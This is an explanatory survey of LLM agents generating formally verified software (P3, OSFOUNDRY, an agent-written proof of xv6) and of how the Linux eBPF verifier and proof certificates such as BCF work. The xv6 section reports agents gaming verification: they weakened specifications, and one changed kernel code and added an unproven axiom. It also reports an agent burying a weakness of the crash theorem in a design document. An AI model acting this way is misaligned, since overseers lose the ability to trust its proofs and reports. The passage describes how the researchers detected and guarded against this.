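*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the largest number in a non-empty list. A fold can compute it by starting from the first entry and going through the rest, keeping the larger of the running maximum and the next entry at each step. This program is correct, and is another form of the repaired maximum program. Suppose a model tries to prove by induction on the rest of the list that the result is always one of the entries. If the list starts with x and y, the running maximum after one step is max(x, y), but the induction hypothesis covers only folds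 that start from x, so the proof gets stuck.

No failing input exists here, but Lean can show the model the open goal, which is the statement it still has to prove, and the facts available at that point. The mismatch between x and max(x, y) suggests first proving the claim for every starting value and then applying it to x. Li and colleagues give this more general statement as the lemma the fold version needs.

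The main kinds of feedback help in different ways. A failing input such as [−3, −5] shows that the program is wrong, and the system can reuse it to test later candidates. An open goal shows where a proof stopped, but if the goal is false, more work on the proof won't help. An error message may identify only a type mismatch or a clause that the solver couldn't prove, and a solver timeout gives the model almost no information.

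*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) compared open goals with timeouts on a larger program. The study used an agent, a language model that can edit files and run tools repeatedly without waiting for a person. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.7 and had 30 minutes to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design, using either Dafny or Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

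With Rocq, the agent finished, producing 1,859 lines of definitions, specifications and proofs, which a separate tool turned into 2,848 lines of C++. The program passed all 265 tests, also written by a model, and didn't crash or hang on any of the 98.2 million generated inputs. With Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines but didn't complete the verification. When the solver timed out, the agent tried other conditions, which led to more timeouts.

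Fang and Xiong's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that explicit proofs suit agents better than automated solvers do. They describe only one run with each tool, and the two runs differed in much more than feedback. The agent wrote its own specifications from the English requirements, so even the properties it had to prove could differ between the two languages. The results of Bursuc and colleagues also suggest the opposite, since their models did best in Dafny and worst in Lean.

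The frequency of feedback may explain part of the difference. Bursuc and colleagues note that a person writing Lean sees the open goals constantly, while their models received them at most five times on an ordinary task. Neither experiment was a controlled comparison, which would hold the model, tasks, checker and number of attempts fixed and change only what the model receives after a failure. Some systems do give models concrete failures to work from. Li and colleagues cite ExVerus, for example, as a tool that repairs Verus proofs by reasoning about counterexamples.

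### Planning the program and the proof together

The fold example also shows that one correct program can be much harder to verify than another. A recursive version, which compares the first entry with the maximum of the rest, needs no extra lemma because each step of the proof follows a step of the program. A model that writes the program before the proof may use the fold because it is shorter, and the need for an extra lemma may then become clear only when the proof fails.

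P3 is a procedure for making this choice earlier. Before writing any code, the model drafts several plans, each giving the program's structure, the library functions it will use, the form of the induction, and the lemmas the proof will need. The model discards any plan that doesn't seem to meet the specification and picks the one that seems to need the least proof. It then writes the program and the proof to match. If Lean reports a small error, the model repairs it in place, but if the proof needs a lemma or algorithm that the plan didn't include, the model goes back to planning. The model judges plans informally and can be wrong, but only Lean can accept the finished proof.

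The easiest program to verify can be inefficient. For example, checking every entry of a sorted list is easier to prove correct than binary search, but much slower. Li and colleagues therefore took two existing benchmarks, Verina and AlgoVeri, and added an English instruction to each task stating the expected algorithm or speed. They counted a task as solved only if the solution passed Lean's check and followed the instruction.

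A third benchmark, Lean4Commit0, is built from 108 open-source libraries. Each task requires several functions and proofs about how they work together. In an example from Fabric, a Python library for running commands on remote machines, the model must prove that looking up a key in the configuration returns the value stored under it, and that when two settings conflict, the one with higher precedence wins. These properties involve both the function that stores values and the one that looks them up, so the model can't verify either function alone.

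With Claude Opus 4.7, the percentages of tasks solved were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No set strategy | Program, then proof | Plan the program only | Plan both (P3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 189 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 74.6 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | 13.9 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 22.2 |

(The 44.8 can't be quite right, since no whole number of tasks out of 77 gives that percentage.)

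Li and colleagues tried four models on the three benchmarks, and P3 had the highest rate in all twelve combinations, beating the better of the two methods without a plan by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. They ran each combination only once, and some differences are small. On Lean4Commit0, 4.6 points is five libraries. The consistency across models is better evidence than any single result, though the twelve comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same tasks.

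Planning also reduced the cost of the hardest quarter of the tasks by up to about 40%. One AlgoVeri task asks for deletion from a balanced search tree. A program-first attempt reached 6,344 lines without completing the proof. P3 compared that approach with rebuilding the tree, chose to rebuild, and finished in 1,105 lines. Li and colleagues attribute only four of P3's 48 failures on Verina tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 to an inadequate plan.

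Success rates have risen quickly. On Verina's 189 Lean tasks, the best single model in Bursuc and colleagues' 2025 experiments solved 15.3%. In the 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 solved 72.0% with no set strategy and 77.2% with P3. Better models account for only part of that increase, because the newer systems could consult Lean throughout and use up to $30 and three hours per task, while the earlier models had five attempts. The best result on Lean4Commit0 was still only 24 of the 108 libraries.

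### Operating systems written or verified by agents

In *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents generated a whole operating system from a specification of about 8,000 lines. The specification describes what each part should do, what the parts may assume about each other, and how they share data when running at the same time. The system boots and passed all 70 functional tests. In a separate trial on 11 recent Linux bugs, a small sample, the agents were 1.8 times as accurate as the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5.

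The specification guides the agents and helps them review each other's work, but no verifier checks the code against it. Zhang and colleagues state that they provide no machine-checked proofs. Tests and reviews by other agents determine whether code is accepted, and these don't guarantee that it meets the specification on all inputs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to prove properties of an existing operating system, xv6, which is a small Unix-like system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The agents wrote proofs in Rocq about the compiled kernel, byte by byte, running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer that includes several processor cores working at once, interrupts, and power failures.

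The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a fixed list of errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, and files that must survive a reboot. It is a safety property of the whole system, so it limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything. The proofs also don't rule out one process leaking information to another.

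The work took 102 days and 7,715 commits (saved sets of changes). Agents wrote 1,266,274 lines of Rocq, and other tools generated another 331,166. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, and paid separately for cloud computers. Whenever the kernel's source changed, its addresses moved and many proofs broke, but an agent typically repaired them in 35 minutes. This makes it practical to verify the compiled program directly and leave the compiler out of the trusted computing base.

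The proofs exposed eleven bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. One came to light when an attempt to prove that the kernel logs every change to a disk block failed. If a program's write to a file stopped partway because some of its memory was unavailable, the kernel kept the partial change in memory without logging it. Later reads could return the new data for a while and then the old data again. Here an unproved obligation revealed a fault in the program, whereas in the fold example it revealed only a missing lemma.

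The agents needed the most help when they didn't know what to prove. They were good at proving precise statements but poor at choosing abstractions, and several times they spent days adding lemmas and case distinctions without getting closer to a proof. A solver with a finite search space would eventually have finished or reported failure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich instead had to notice that the work wasn't converging, discard it, and start again with a clearer goal. One agent had made no progress on a difficult proof for about two days when two other agents reviewed its design. After around ten exchanges, the first agent completed the proof in about two hours.

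Early on, agents would also weaken a function's specification to make its proof easier. While working on a function that allocates space for files, one agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, to get around a bug it hadn't recognized. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore set up an automated job to list every axiom the main theorem depended on, much as the vericoding script looks for "sorry".

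They didn't have to trust the specifications of individual functions. If two of these didn't fit together, or one was too weak, the proof of the main theorem would fail. What people still had to trust was the meaning of the main theorem. Its statement depends on 630 definitions, which take up 4,627 lines:

- 1,797 lines model the devices, such as the disk and the console.
- 1,591 lines describe the permitted console output.
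- 1,202 lines model the machine and its shared memory.
- 37 lines describe the initial disk.

These definitions are less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote, but Rocq can't check whether they match the real machine or what people want from it. The statement also relies on about 21,000 lines translated from Sail, an existing formal model of RISC-V processors. The proof effort uncovered a bug in that model too. People also have to trust Rocq's core, the translator for the Sail model, and a script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq.

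A theorem can be true but too weak. At one stage, the theorem about surviving crashes assumed that every reboot started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover files saved before a crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

To check the machine model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with what the model allowed. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always handled requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The original proofs about the disk driver were valid only for a disk that kept requests in order, so the researchers had to correct the model and revise the proofs.

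## How the Linux kernel decides whether a program is safe to load

Linux has to decide automatically whether an eBPF program is safe while someone waits to load it, normally without a proof from the author, whereas the proofs about xv6 took months. The kernel's verifier can do this because it checks only safety and is allowed to reject some safe programs.

### From bytecode to a hook

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C. A compiler turns the C into bytecode, which is a set of instructions for a simple imaginary processor with eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. Registers r1 to r5 hold the arguments of function calls, and r0 holds the result. Register r10 points to the program's stack, a working area of at most 512 bytes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*.

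*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the kernel loads and runs a program. A system call passes the bytecode to the kernel, where the verifier analyses it. If the verifier accepts the program, a just-in-time compiler translates the bytecode into machine code for the processor. The kernel then attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's code such as where it receives a network packet, and runs the program whenever it reaches that point.

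The machine code runs inside the kernel at full speed. The kernel adds run-time checks for a few operations, such as division by zero, but the verifier has to rule out almost all other unsafe behavior before the program runs.

### What the verifier must establish

Before accepting a program, the verifier checks the following:

- Memory: every read and write stays inside an object the program may use, and the program reads a register or stack slot only after writing to it.
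- Pointers: the program uses only valid pointers as addresses. Adding two pointers, for example, gives an ordinary number that it can't use to reach memory. If a pointer may be null, the program must test it first.
- Calls: the program calls only functions that the kernel offers to programs of its type, and passes valid arguments. If a call returns a reference to a kernel object such as a socket, the program must release it before it ends.
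- Time: the program finishes on every input.

The functions a program is permitted to call determine much of what a "safe" program can do. A tracing program, which observes the running kernel, can call a function that reads arbitrary memory, but a networking program can't. Tracing programs can also overwrite the memory of the current user process, although only the administrator can load them and the kernel prints a warning. The verifier therefore protects the kernel from crashes and corruption, but doesn't by itself keep data secret.

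The analysis has two steps. The first examines the jumps between instructions and rejects any program with unreachable instructions. Linux has accepted bounded loops since version 5.3 in 2019, although the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* still states that this step rejects all loops. The second step simulates the program from its first instruction.

### Describing many values at once

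The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which means that it runs the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of the actual numbers a test would use. If r1 is in the range [2, 6], an instruction that adds 10 to it gives [12, 16], so one step covers all five possible values.

Each step must be sound, meaning that the description after an instruction includes every value the instruction could produce from the values described before it. The descriptions then cover every real run, so an access that is safe for all the described values is safe whenever the program runs. A description may also include values that never occur, which can make the verifier reject a safe program but can't make it accept an unsafe one.

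The verifier records whether each register is unwritten, holds an ordinary number or holds a particular kind of pointer. For a pointer, it also records how far the program has moved the pointer from the start of the object. Part of that offset may be a known constant, and the verifier describes the unknown part the same way it describes ordinary numbers.

The simplest description of a register is a range, from the smallest value it can hold to the largest. Linux has needed several ranges per register because the same bits can stand for different numbers. Sixty-four 1s mean −1 if the program treats the register as signed, and 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 if it treats it as unsigned. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) analyses version 7.1-rc1, in which each register has a signed and an unsigned range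 for all 64 bits, and another such pair for the lower 32.

Each register also has a tristate number, or tnum, which records for every bit whether it is 0, 1 or unknown. The kernel stores this as two ordinary numbers. The mask has a 1 wherever the bit is unknown, and the value has a 1 wherever the bit is known to be 1. A number x fits the description if

x AND (NOT mask) = value,

in other words if it agrees with the value wherever the mask is 0.

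Suppose x is completely unknown and the program computes x AND 6. In binary, 6 is 110, so only the second and third bits from the right can be 1. The mask of the result is 110 and the value is 000, which leaves four possibilities: 0, 2, 4 and 6. A range could only narrow the result to [0, 6], which also includes 1, 3 and 5.

Sometimes the range is more precise than the tnum. The kernel documentation gives an example in which a program reads a byte, sets one of its bits to 1 with OR, and then adds 1. (The prefix 0x marks hexadecimal, so 0x40 is 64.)

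| Instruction | Range | Value | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a byte | [0, 255] | 0x0 | 0xff |
| OR with 0x40 | [64, 255] | 0x40 | 0xbf |
| Add 1 | [65, 256] | 0x0 | 0x1ff |

After the OR, the tnum excludes 128, which is within the range but has a 0 in the bit the program just set. After the addition, a carry may have changed any of the lowest nine bits, so the tnum allows every value from 0 to 511, and the range is more precise.

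The kernel finds the bits that a carry could change by comparing two sums. The sum is 0x40 + 1 = 0x41 if every unknown bit is 0, and 0xff + 1 = 0x100 if every unknown bit is 1. A bit of the result is unknown if it differs between these sums or was already unknown in one of the numbers being added. This takes only a few machine operations, however many values the tnums describe.

After each instruction, the verifier uses each description of a value to tighten the others. Vishwanathan and colleagues show that this tightening can be incomplete. For example, a value might have the range [10, 14] and the tnum 1x0x, where x marks an unknown bit. The tnum allows 8, 9, 12 and 13, so only 12 and 13 fit both descriptions. But the verifier passes little more than outer limits and leading bits between the two. The tnum's largest member reduces the range to [10, 13], and the tightening stops there because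 10 is already above the tnum's smallest member. The resulting range is sound but still includes 10 and 11, which are impossible.

In April, Zingerman (2026) contributed kernel code that replaces each pair of signed and unsigned ranges with one circular range. A comment in the Linux kernel (2026) source describes the 32-bit numbers as running clockwise around a circle, with 0 at the top and the largest unsigned number just before it. A range is an arc of this circle, stored as a starting point and a length. The signed numbers −1 and 0 are neighbors on the circle, so an arc can contain just those two. An ordinary unsigned range would have to run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 to include both.

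### How a bounds check changes the verdict

Suppose r1 points to a 16-byte entry in a map, a table in which eBPF programs store data, and the program reads one byte of the entry at a position that it takes from a network packet:

```
r2 = a byte from the packet
if r2 > 15 goto out
r1 = r1 + r2
r0 = the byte at address r1
```

After the first line, r2 is in [0, 255]. The second line splits the analysis in two. On the path that jumps to "out", r2 is in [16, 255], and on the path that continues, it is in [0, 15]. The third line moves the pointer, so its offset from the start of the entry is also in [0, 15].

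At the last line, the verifier checks that the smallest possible offset is not negative and that

largest possible offset + number of bytes accessed ≤ size of the object.

Here the largest offset is 15, and 15 + 1 = 16, so the read is safe. If the programmer had written "r2 > 16", the largest offset would be 16, and the verifier would reject the program because 16 + 1 = 17, which exceeds 16. Without any test, the largest offset would be 255, and the verifier would reject the program even if it would never process a packet containing a number above 15.

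A four-byte read would also fail after the original test, since 15 + 4 = 19. The programmer could replace the test with r2 = r2 AND 12, which leaves only the offsets 0, 4, 8 and 12. The furthest read then ends at 12 + 4 = 16. The tnum also shows that each of these offsets is a multiple of four, which matters because the verifier enforces alignment for some kinds of access.

Packets need a different check because their length is unknown until they arrive. In an example from the kernel documentation, registers r3 and r4 point to the start and end of the packet. The program copies r3 to r5, adds 14 to r5, and jumps away if r5 is beyond r4. If it doesn't jump, the packet must have at least 14 bytes. The verifier records this for r3 and then accepts a two-byte read at offset 12, which covers the last two of those bytes. The program may not read anything from r5, because r5 already points past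 the 14 bytes that were checked.

The program may also add an unknown number to a packet pointer, for instance to skip a header of variable length. The verifier gives the result an identifier that all its copies share, so checking one copy against the end of the packet counts for all of them. If the unknown number could need more than 16 bits, the addition might wrap around to an address before the packet, so the verifier ignores any later check against the end and rejects reads through the pointer.

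### Following every path

When the verifier can't determine which way a branch will go, it simulates both sides. The number of paths can double at each branch, so a program with 20 independent branches may have 1,048,576 paths. The kernel documentation gives a limit of one million simulated instructions. An instruction counts each time the verifier simulates it, so a short program can exceed this limit. The documentation also gives a separate limit of 4,096 instructions on the length of a program loaded by an unprivileged user.

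To stay within the limit, the verifier skips work it has already done. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) uses a six-instruction program in which the second instruction may jump over the third. The verifier first simulates all six, saving its description of the registers and stack when it reaches the fourth. It then returns to the branch and follows the jump to the fourth instruction. If the saved description covers the current one, the verifier can stop there, having simulated six instructions instead of nine, because it has already shown that the rest of the program is safe.

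This shortcut, called state pruning, is safe only if the first visit covered every value possible on the second. If r1 was in [0, 10] on the first visit and is exactly 0 on the second, the earlier analysis still applies. If these are reversed, the verifier must continue, because it has not examined the values from 1 to 10. Zingerman notes that with circular ranges the verifier has to compare whole arcs, because an arc can include both the smallest and the largest number and still leave a gap between them.

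Two descriptions rarely match in every detail, so much of the verifier's development has gone into finding details it can ignore. The simplest case is a register that the program overwrites before reading it again. In one example from the documentation, r0 is 1 on one path and 0 on the other when the paths meet, but the next instruction copies r1 into r0. The earlier value can't affect anything, so the verifier leaves it out of the comparison. Linux 7.1 applies a new analysis of this kind to the stack. According to Torvalds in *Pull bpf updates from Alexei Starovoitov*, it halved the verification time of some programs.

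The verifier can also ignore the exact value of many numbers that the program reads. If the program only adds a number to a running total, any other number would be equally safe. But if the program passes the number to a kernel function as the size of a buffer, the value matters for safety, so the verifier works backward through the instructions and marks the registers the number came from. Later comparisons then take the values of those registers into account.

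In the maximum program from the first section, the comparison of a[i] with m can go either way on every pass, so a list of 100 entries gives 2¹⁰⁰ paths. But the two branches after each comparison differ only in the value of m, and no memory access depends on m. The verifier can therefore stop checking the second branch soon after it rejoins the first, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list instead of doubling with each entry.

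The verifier still has to simulate the loop pass by pass, with i equal to 0, then 1, then 2. If n could be as large as four billion, the simulation would hit the limit of one million instructions, and the verifier would reject the program even though it would finish on every input. The programmer would have to cap n at a small constant.

The verifier can also reject a safe program because of a path that can never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues give the example of a register with the range [0, 15] and a tnum whose bits are all known, so its value must be 15. An older version of the verifier checked only the range at a branch that required the register to be at most 10. It treated the branch as possible and narrowed the range to [0, 10], which contradicts the tnum. It then used the tnum to raise the lower limit, which made the range [15, 10]. The verifier reset the range to "any number" and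 continued along the impossible path, where it might find an access that looked unsafe.

Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which an entire cluster lost connectivity because machines rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking system, after a reboot.

They fix this by detecting the contradiction as soon as it appears. To check whether a range and a tnum have a number in common, the verifier tests whether the lowest number in the range fits the tnum. If it doesn't, the verifier jumps to the next number that does. For the range [5, 11] and the tnum x100, which allows 4 and 12, 5 doesn't fit and the next number that does is 12. Since 12 is above 11, no number fits both descriptions, and the path can't run. The complete check covers all five descriptions of a register and added 1.48% to verification time on average. Linux has adopted the function that finds the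 next number.

### Two stack traces in an 800-byte buffer

Some false rejections have nothing to do with branches or contradictions. Cai and colleagues describe a program that stores two stack traces, records of which functions are currently running, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form it is:

```
usize = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if usize < 0 then return 0
ksize = get_stack(buffer + usize, 800 - usize)
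```

The function get_stack takes a place to write to and a maximum length. It returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if it failed. After the first call and the test, usize is between 0 and 800. The second call starts writing where the first trace ended and may use only the space that remains. If the first trace took 300 bytes, the second starts at offset 300 and has at most 500 bytes. Whatever usize is, the second write must end by byte

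usize + (800 − usize) = 800.

The verifier tracks the ranges of the offset and the length separately instead of using this formula. It records that the offset is in [0, 800], then calculates the length as 800 minus a number in [0, 800], which is also in [0, 800]. When it checks the second call, it adds the largest offset to the largest length, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

The offset and the length can each be 800, but never in the same run. Because the two ranges describe these numbers independently, they allow 801 × 801 = 641,601 combinations, of which only 801 can occur. Narrower ranges wouldn't help, because [0, 800] is already the smallest range that contains every possible value for both.

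Cai and colleagues write that the verifier "loses all correlations between values computed from a shared symbolic source", which is slightly too strong. As the packet example showed, the verifier records when two pointers are copies of each other, and the changes that Torvalds lists for Linux 7.1 include fixes to how it tracks registers that differ by a constant. But these special cases don't cover a length that shrinks as an offset grows.

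The programmer could get the program accepted by making the buffer 1,600 bytes long, but half of it would always stay empty. The programmer could instead leave the program unchanged and supply a certificate that the sum is always 800.

### Recording relations between values

Ranges and tnums are non-relational, because each one describes a single register. A relational domain can also record facts that connect two or more of them. *PREVAIL Understanding the Windows eBPF Verifier* (2023) places three well-known domains in this group, called zones, octagons and polyhedra. They differ in the inequalities they can express:

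| Domain | Inequalities, besides limits on single values | Can it show that offset + length is at most 800? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | none | no |
| Zones | x − y ≤ c | no |
| Octagons | x − y ≤ c and x + y ≤ c | yes |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequality, such as 3x + 2y − z ≤ c | yes |

Zones need the least computation of the three relational domains. They can't record a sum, so they don't help with the 800-byte buffer, but they suit programs that compare an index with a length. Suppose a program checks that i < n, where n is in [0, 255], and only afterward checks that n ≤ 16. With ranges, the first check gives i ≤ 254. The second check narrows the range of n but not of i, so a read at position i in a 16-byte array looks unsafe. With zones, the analysis records i − n ≤ −1 after the first check. Adding n ≤ 16 gives i ≤ 15, so the read is safe.

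Gershuni, Amit and colleagues presented PREVAIL, a zone-based eBPF verifier that Windows now uses, in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (2019). They tested it on hundreds of real eBPF programs and found that it raised no more false alarms than the Linux verifier. They also report that zones were as precise in practice as octagons and polyhedra. That result depends on which programs people were writing in 2019, and the choice between zones and octagons does matter for the 800-byte program.

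PREVAIL also accepted programs with loops, and in a talk about it Gershuni named the lack of loops as one of the Linux verifier's main limitations. Linux 5.3 largely removed that difference a few months later, but unlike PREVAIL, it simulates each loop's passes one at a time.

When two paths meet, PREVAIL, unlike Linux, merges their descriptions into one, so the work doesn't double at every branch. But merging loses information. Suppose one path sets the offset to 0 and the length to 800, while another sets both to 400. Both are safe for an 800-byte buffer. If a verifier merges them using ranges alone, the offset is in [0, 400] and the length in [400, 800], so a write could appear to end at byte 1,200. Linux would check the two paths separately and accept both. This is partly why it can manage without relational domains, although it has to check more paths.

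Relational domains take more memory and time than ranges. A verifier that used zones to track the eleven registers and 64 eight-byte stack slots might have to store a limit on the difference between any two of them, in each direction. That makes 75 × 74 = 5,550 limits, compared with 75 ranges. Whenever the program adds a fact, the verifier also has to combine it with the others to work out what follows, as in the example with i and n. The standard method for doing this from scratch takes time proportional to the cube of the number of values tracked. Linux would need this extra memory and time for each of the many states it saves for pruning.

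The eBPF developer ecree (2019) raised a different problem when the two approaches were new. *Should verification be done in the kernel?* points out that zones can record either limits on differences or facts about divisibility, but not both at once. Linux needs divisibility facts to check alignment, for instance to show that an unknown offset is always two more than a multiple of four. A verifier could keep a tnum for each register alongside the zones, so the objection seems to apply mainly to divisibility facts that connect two registers.

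Cai and colleagues consider relational domains impractical inside the kernel because they would run slowly and require much more code. The extra code would affect safety as well as maintenance, since all of the verifier's code is part of the trusted computing base. The verifier's main source file still had 20,000 lines after the developers moved 8,000 lines into other files for Linux 7.1.

### Java and WebAssembly check bounds at run time

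Java and WebAssembly, a bytecode that web browsers run, also check programs when loading them, but these checks mostly concern types. For example, Java's verifier makes sure that a program never treats an integer as a reference to an object. The verifier doesn't try to show that array indexes are in range. Instead, the program checks each index as it runs and raises an exception if it is outside the array.

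Each WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, and the engine that runs it stops any access outside that block. The engine doesn't check the bounds of individual arrays within the block, so a C program compiled to WebAssembly can write past the end of an 800-byte buffer and damage its own data, but not the browser's.

Both systems would accept a version of the program with the two stack traces, because neither requires proof in advance that the sum is 800. They check programs at runtime instead, which adds overhead and means a program can fail partway through. Both also accept programs that never finish, and rely on the browser or operating system to stop them. Stopping an eBPF program partway is harder, because it may be holding a reference to a kernel object that it was going to release later.

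## Proofs supplied with the program

Java and WebAssembly check bounds at run time. Proof-carrying code keeps the check at load time, but whoever supplies the program has to find the proof, which is the hard part.

In Necula and Lee's 1996 design, the safety policy might allow a packet filter to read only the packet and its own scratch memory. When someone submits machine code with a proof, the kernel scans the code once and derives the statement that must be true for the code to obey the policy. If the code reads from address r1 + r2, for example, the statement includes the condition that this address is always in permitted memory. The kernel then checks that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof establishes this statement rather than an easier one.

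Checking a proof takes less work than finding one because the proof already records every choice. A proof is a list of steps, each naming a rule and the earlier steps it relies on. Suppose there are 50 rules, and each combines two of 30 earlier conclusions. Someone searching blindly for the next step has 50 × 30 × 30 = 45,000 possibilities, and the number multiplies with every further step. The checker checks only the step it is given. SMT solvers search much more cleverly, but the search can still become enormous on hard formulas. The checker's work depends mainly on the length of the proof, though some true statements have only very long proofs.

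If an attacker changes the code but keeps the proof, the kernel derives a new statement from the changed code. The kernel rejects the code unless the old proof also establishes this new statement, in which case the changed code is safe too. A forged proof should therefore only waste the time the kernel spends rejecting it. This assumes that the checker is sound and always terminates.

### Getting the eBPF verifier past a rejection

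Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, proposed applying the idea to eBPF, partly because attackers could exploit bugs in the existing verifier. Applications would supply proofs and the kernel would check them. Cai and colleagues report that the project, ExoBPF, produced very large proofs and was abandoned.

Two newer systems keep the existing verifier and use a proof only where the verifier can't proceed on its own. The first is the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), described in a paper at the SOSP 2025 conference. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* submitted it to the kernel's developers as a set of proposed changes.

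Let C be the safety condition that the verifier can't establish, such as "this write ends by byte 800". Let P be the path condition, which is what must be true of the program's values for it to reach this point along this path. The write is safe if C holds whenever P does. As with the SMT queries for the maximum program, the useful formula is the opposite:

P and not C.

If no values make this formula true, no run can follow the path and violate C.

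To build the formula, the verifier goes back to the instructions that computed the registers involved and gives each unknown input a symbol. It then steps forward through those instructions, recording each calculation exactly. After r2 = r1 + 10, for example, it stores the expression r1 + 10 for r2 instead of a range. The kernel sends the formula to user space, where the SMT solver cvc5 tries to refute it. If cvc5 succeeds, it outputs the proof as a certificate. The kernel checks that the certificate starts from the formula it sent and reaches a contradiction through valid steps. The verifier can then continue as if it had established C itself.

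The same method can remove paths that never run. In one of Sun's examples, a program takes a random 32-bit number, shifts it right by 31 places, and ANDs the result with −134. The shift copies the sign bit into every position, giving 0 or −1, so the AND gives 0 or −134. The program next tests whether the result is −136. If it were, the program would read a register it had never written.

The existing verifier rejects the program because its tnum treats each unknown bit separately, and −136 differs from −134 in only one bit. BCF records the calculation itself, so the solver can show that the result is never −136. The certificate for this small fact has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long.

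Sun compares a solver of more than 500,000 lines of code, which the kernel doesn't have to trust, with a checker of about 5,000 lines. The certificates in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took up to about three seconds on the largest.

### Asking for a proof or attaching it in advance

BCF pauses the verifier in the middle of its analysis, saves its state, and waits for a proof. The proof always concerns the exact formula that the running kernel produced. But the machine loading the program needs access to a solver, and loading can't finish until the solver does.

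The second system, Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte presented in 2026, does this work at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the places where it would get stuck, and stores a certificate for each in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver. But the copy has to predict what the kernel's verifier will do, and that verifier changes with almost every release. If the prediction is wrong, the kernel may need a certificate that the file doesn't contain. That would cause a false rejection, but not a false acceptance.

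With BCF, the kernel could verify 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The full collection contains 1,588 program files. Sun told the eBPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov that the smaller number comes from removing near-duplicates, since many files were the same source compiled with different settings. Sun treated two files as duplicates if the verifier analysed the same number of instructions and states for both. The 512 programs are a better guide than the 1,588 files, but some may still share a cause of rejection. Starovoitov had looked through many of the failures and found lots of them similar.

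Cai and colleagues later loaded all 1,588 files on a kernel with BCF, which accepted 1,226 of them (77%). They report that BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF together recovered thousands of programs, but give no separate figure for Proof-Carrying BPF. BCF's collection is too small to supply thousands on its own, so the total would have to include other programs or count some twice.

### The certificate for the 800-byte buffer

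The program with the two stack traces needs a certificate because the verifier tracks the offset and the length of the second write separately, and so misses that they always add up to 800. Let s be the number of bytes the first trace used. The second write starts at offset o and ends at

e = o + (800 − s).

In ordinary arithmetic, o is simply s. In the kernel's formula, o is what the processor computes: it widens s from 32 to 64 bits, adds it to an offset of zero, and keeps the lowest 32 bits. The path condition P is 0 ≤ s ≤ 800, and the safety condition C is e ≤ 800. The certificate must therefore show that no s satisfies both 0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and e > 800. It does so in 33 steps, numbered from 0, which take up 852 bytes:

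| Steps | Conclusion | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false | Direct calculation |
| 1 | s + (800 + (−s)) = 800 | s and −s cancel |
| 2 | 800 − s = 800 + (−s) | Subtracting s is the same as adding −s |
| 3–22 | o = s | Widening, adding zero and narrowing change nothing |
| 23 | e = s + (800 + (−s)) | Steps 2 and 22, put into the definition of e |
| 24 | e = 800 | Steps 23 and 1 |
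| 25–29 | e > 800 is false | Steps 24 and 0, after turning e > 800 into 800 < e |
| 30 | P and not C | The assumption to refute |
| 31 | e > 800 | Part of step 30 |
| 32 | Contradiction | Steps 31 and 29 |

A person would write this proof in one line. The certificate has 33 steps, most of them needed because the checker cannot accept a step as obvious. Twenty of the steps only handle the conversion from 32 to 64 bits and back.

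The certificate never uses P, because the offset s and the length add up to 800 whatever the value of s. If s were 5,000, for example, the length would be −4,200. A write at offset 5,000 would be unsafe, but the verifier has already ruled it out by limiting both the offset and the length to between 0 and 800. The certificate adds only the sum, which the verifier was missing.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

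Sun gives several reasons why BCF's checker should be easier to maintain than the verifier. The checker scans a list of steps once. Its 50 rules are independent, so a developer can understand one without the others, and adding a rule doesn't break the existing ones. In Sun's tests, automatic tools for detecting memory errors found none in the checker.

Someone reading the checker's code can consider each rule separately, but a single unsound rule makes the whole checker unsound, because a proof can reach any conclusion from one false statement.

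Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to state precisely what BCF's checker does and prove it sound:

- One bug let certain steps through unchecked. The checker read the conclusion in the certificate and accepted it.
- Six bugs were unsound rules. One of these rules reordered numbers joined end to end as if the order didn't matter, which is like treating 12 and 21 as equal.
- Four came from missing checks, such as a rule for true-or-false statements that also accepted machine words.
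- Two were memory errors, one of which wrote past the end of an array in the kernel.

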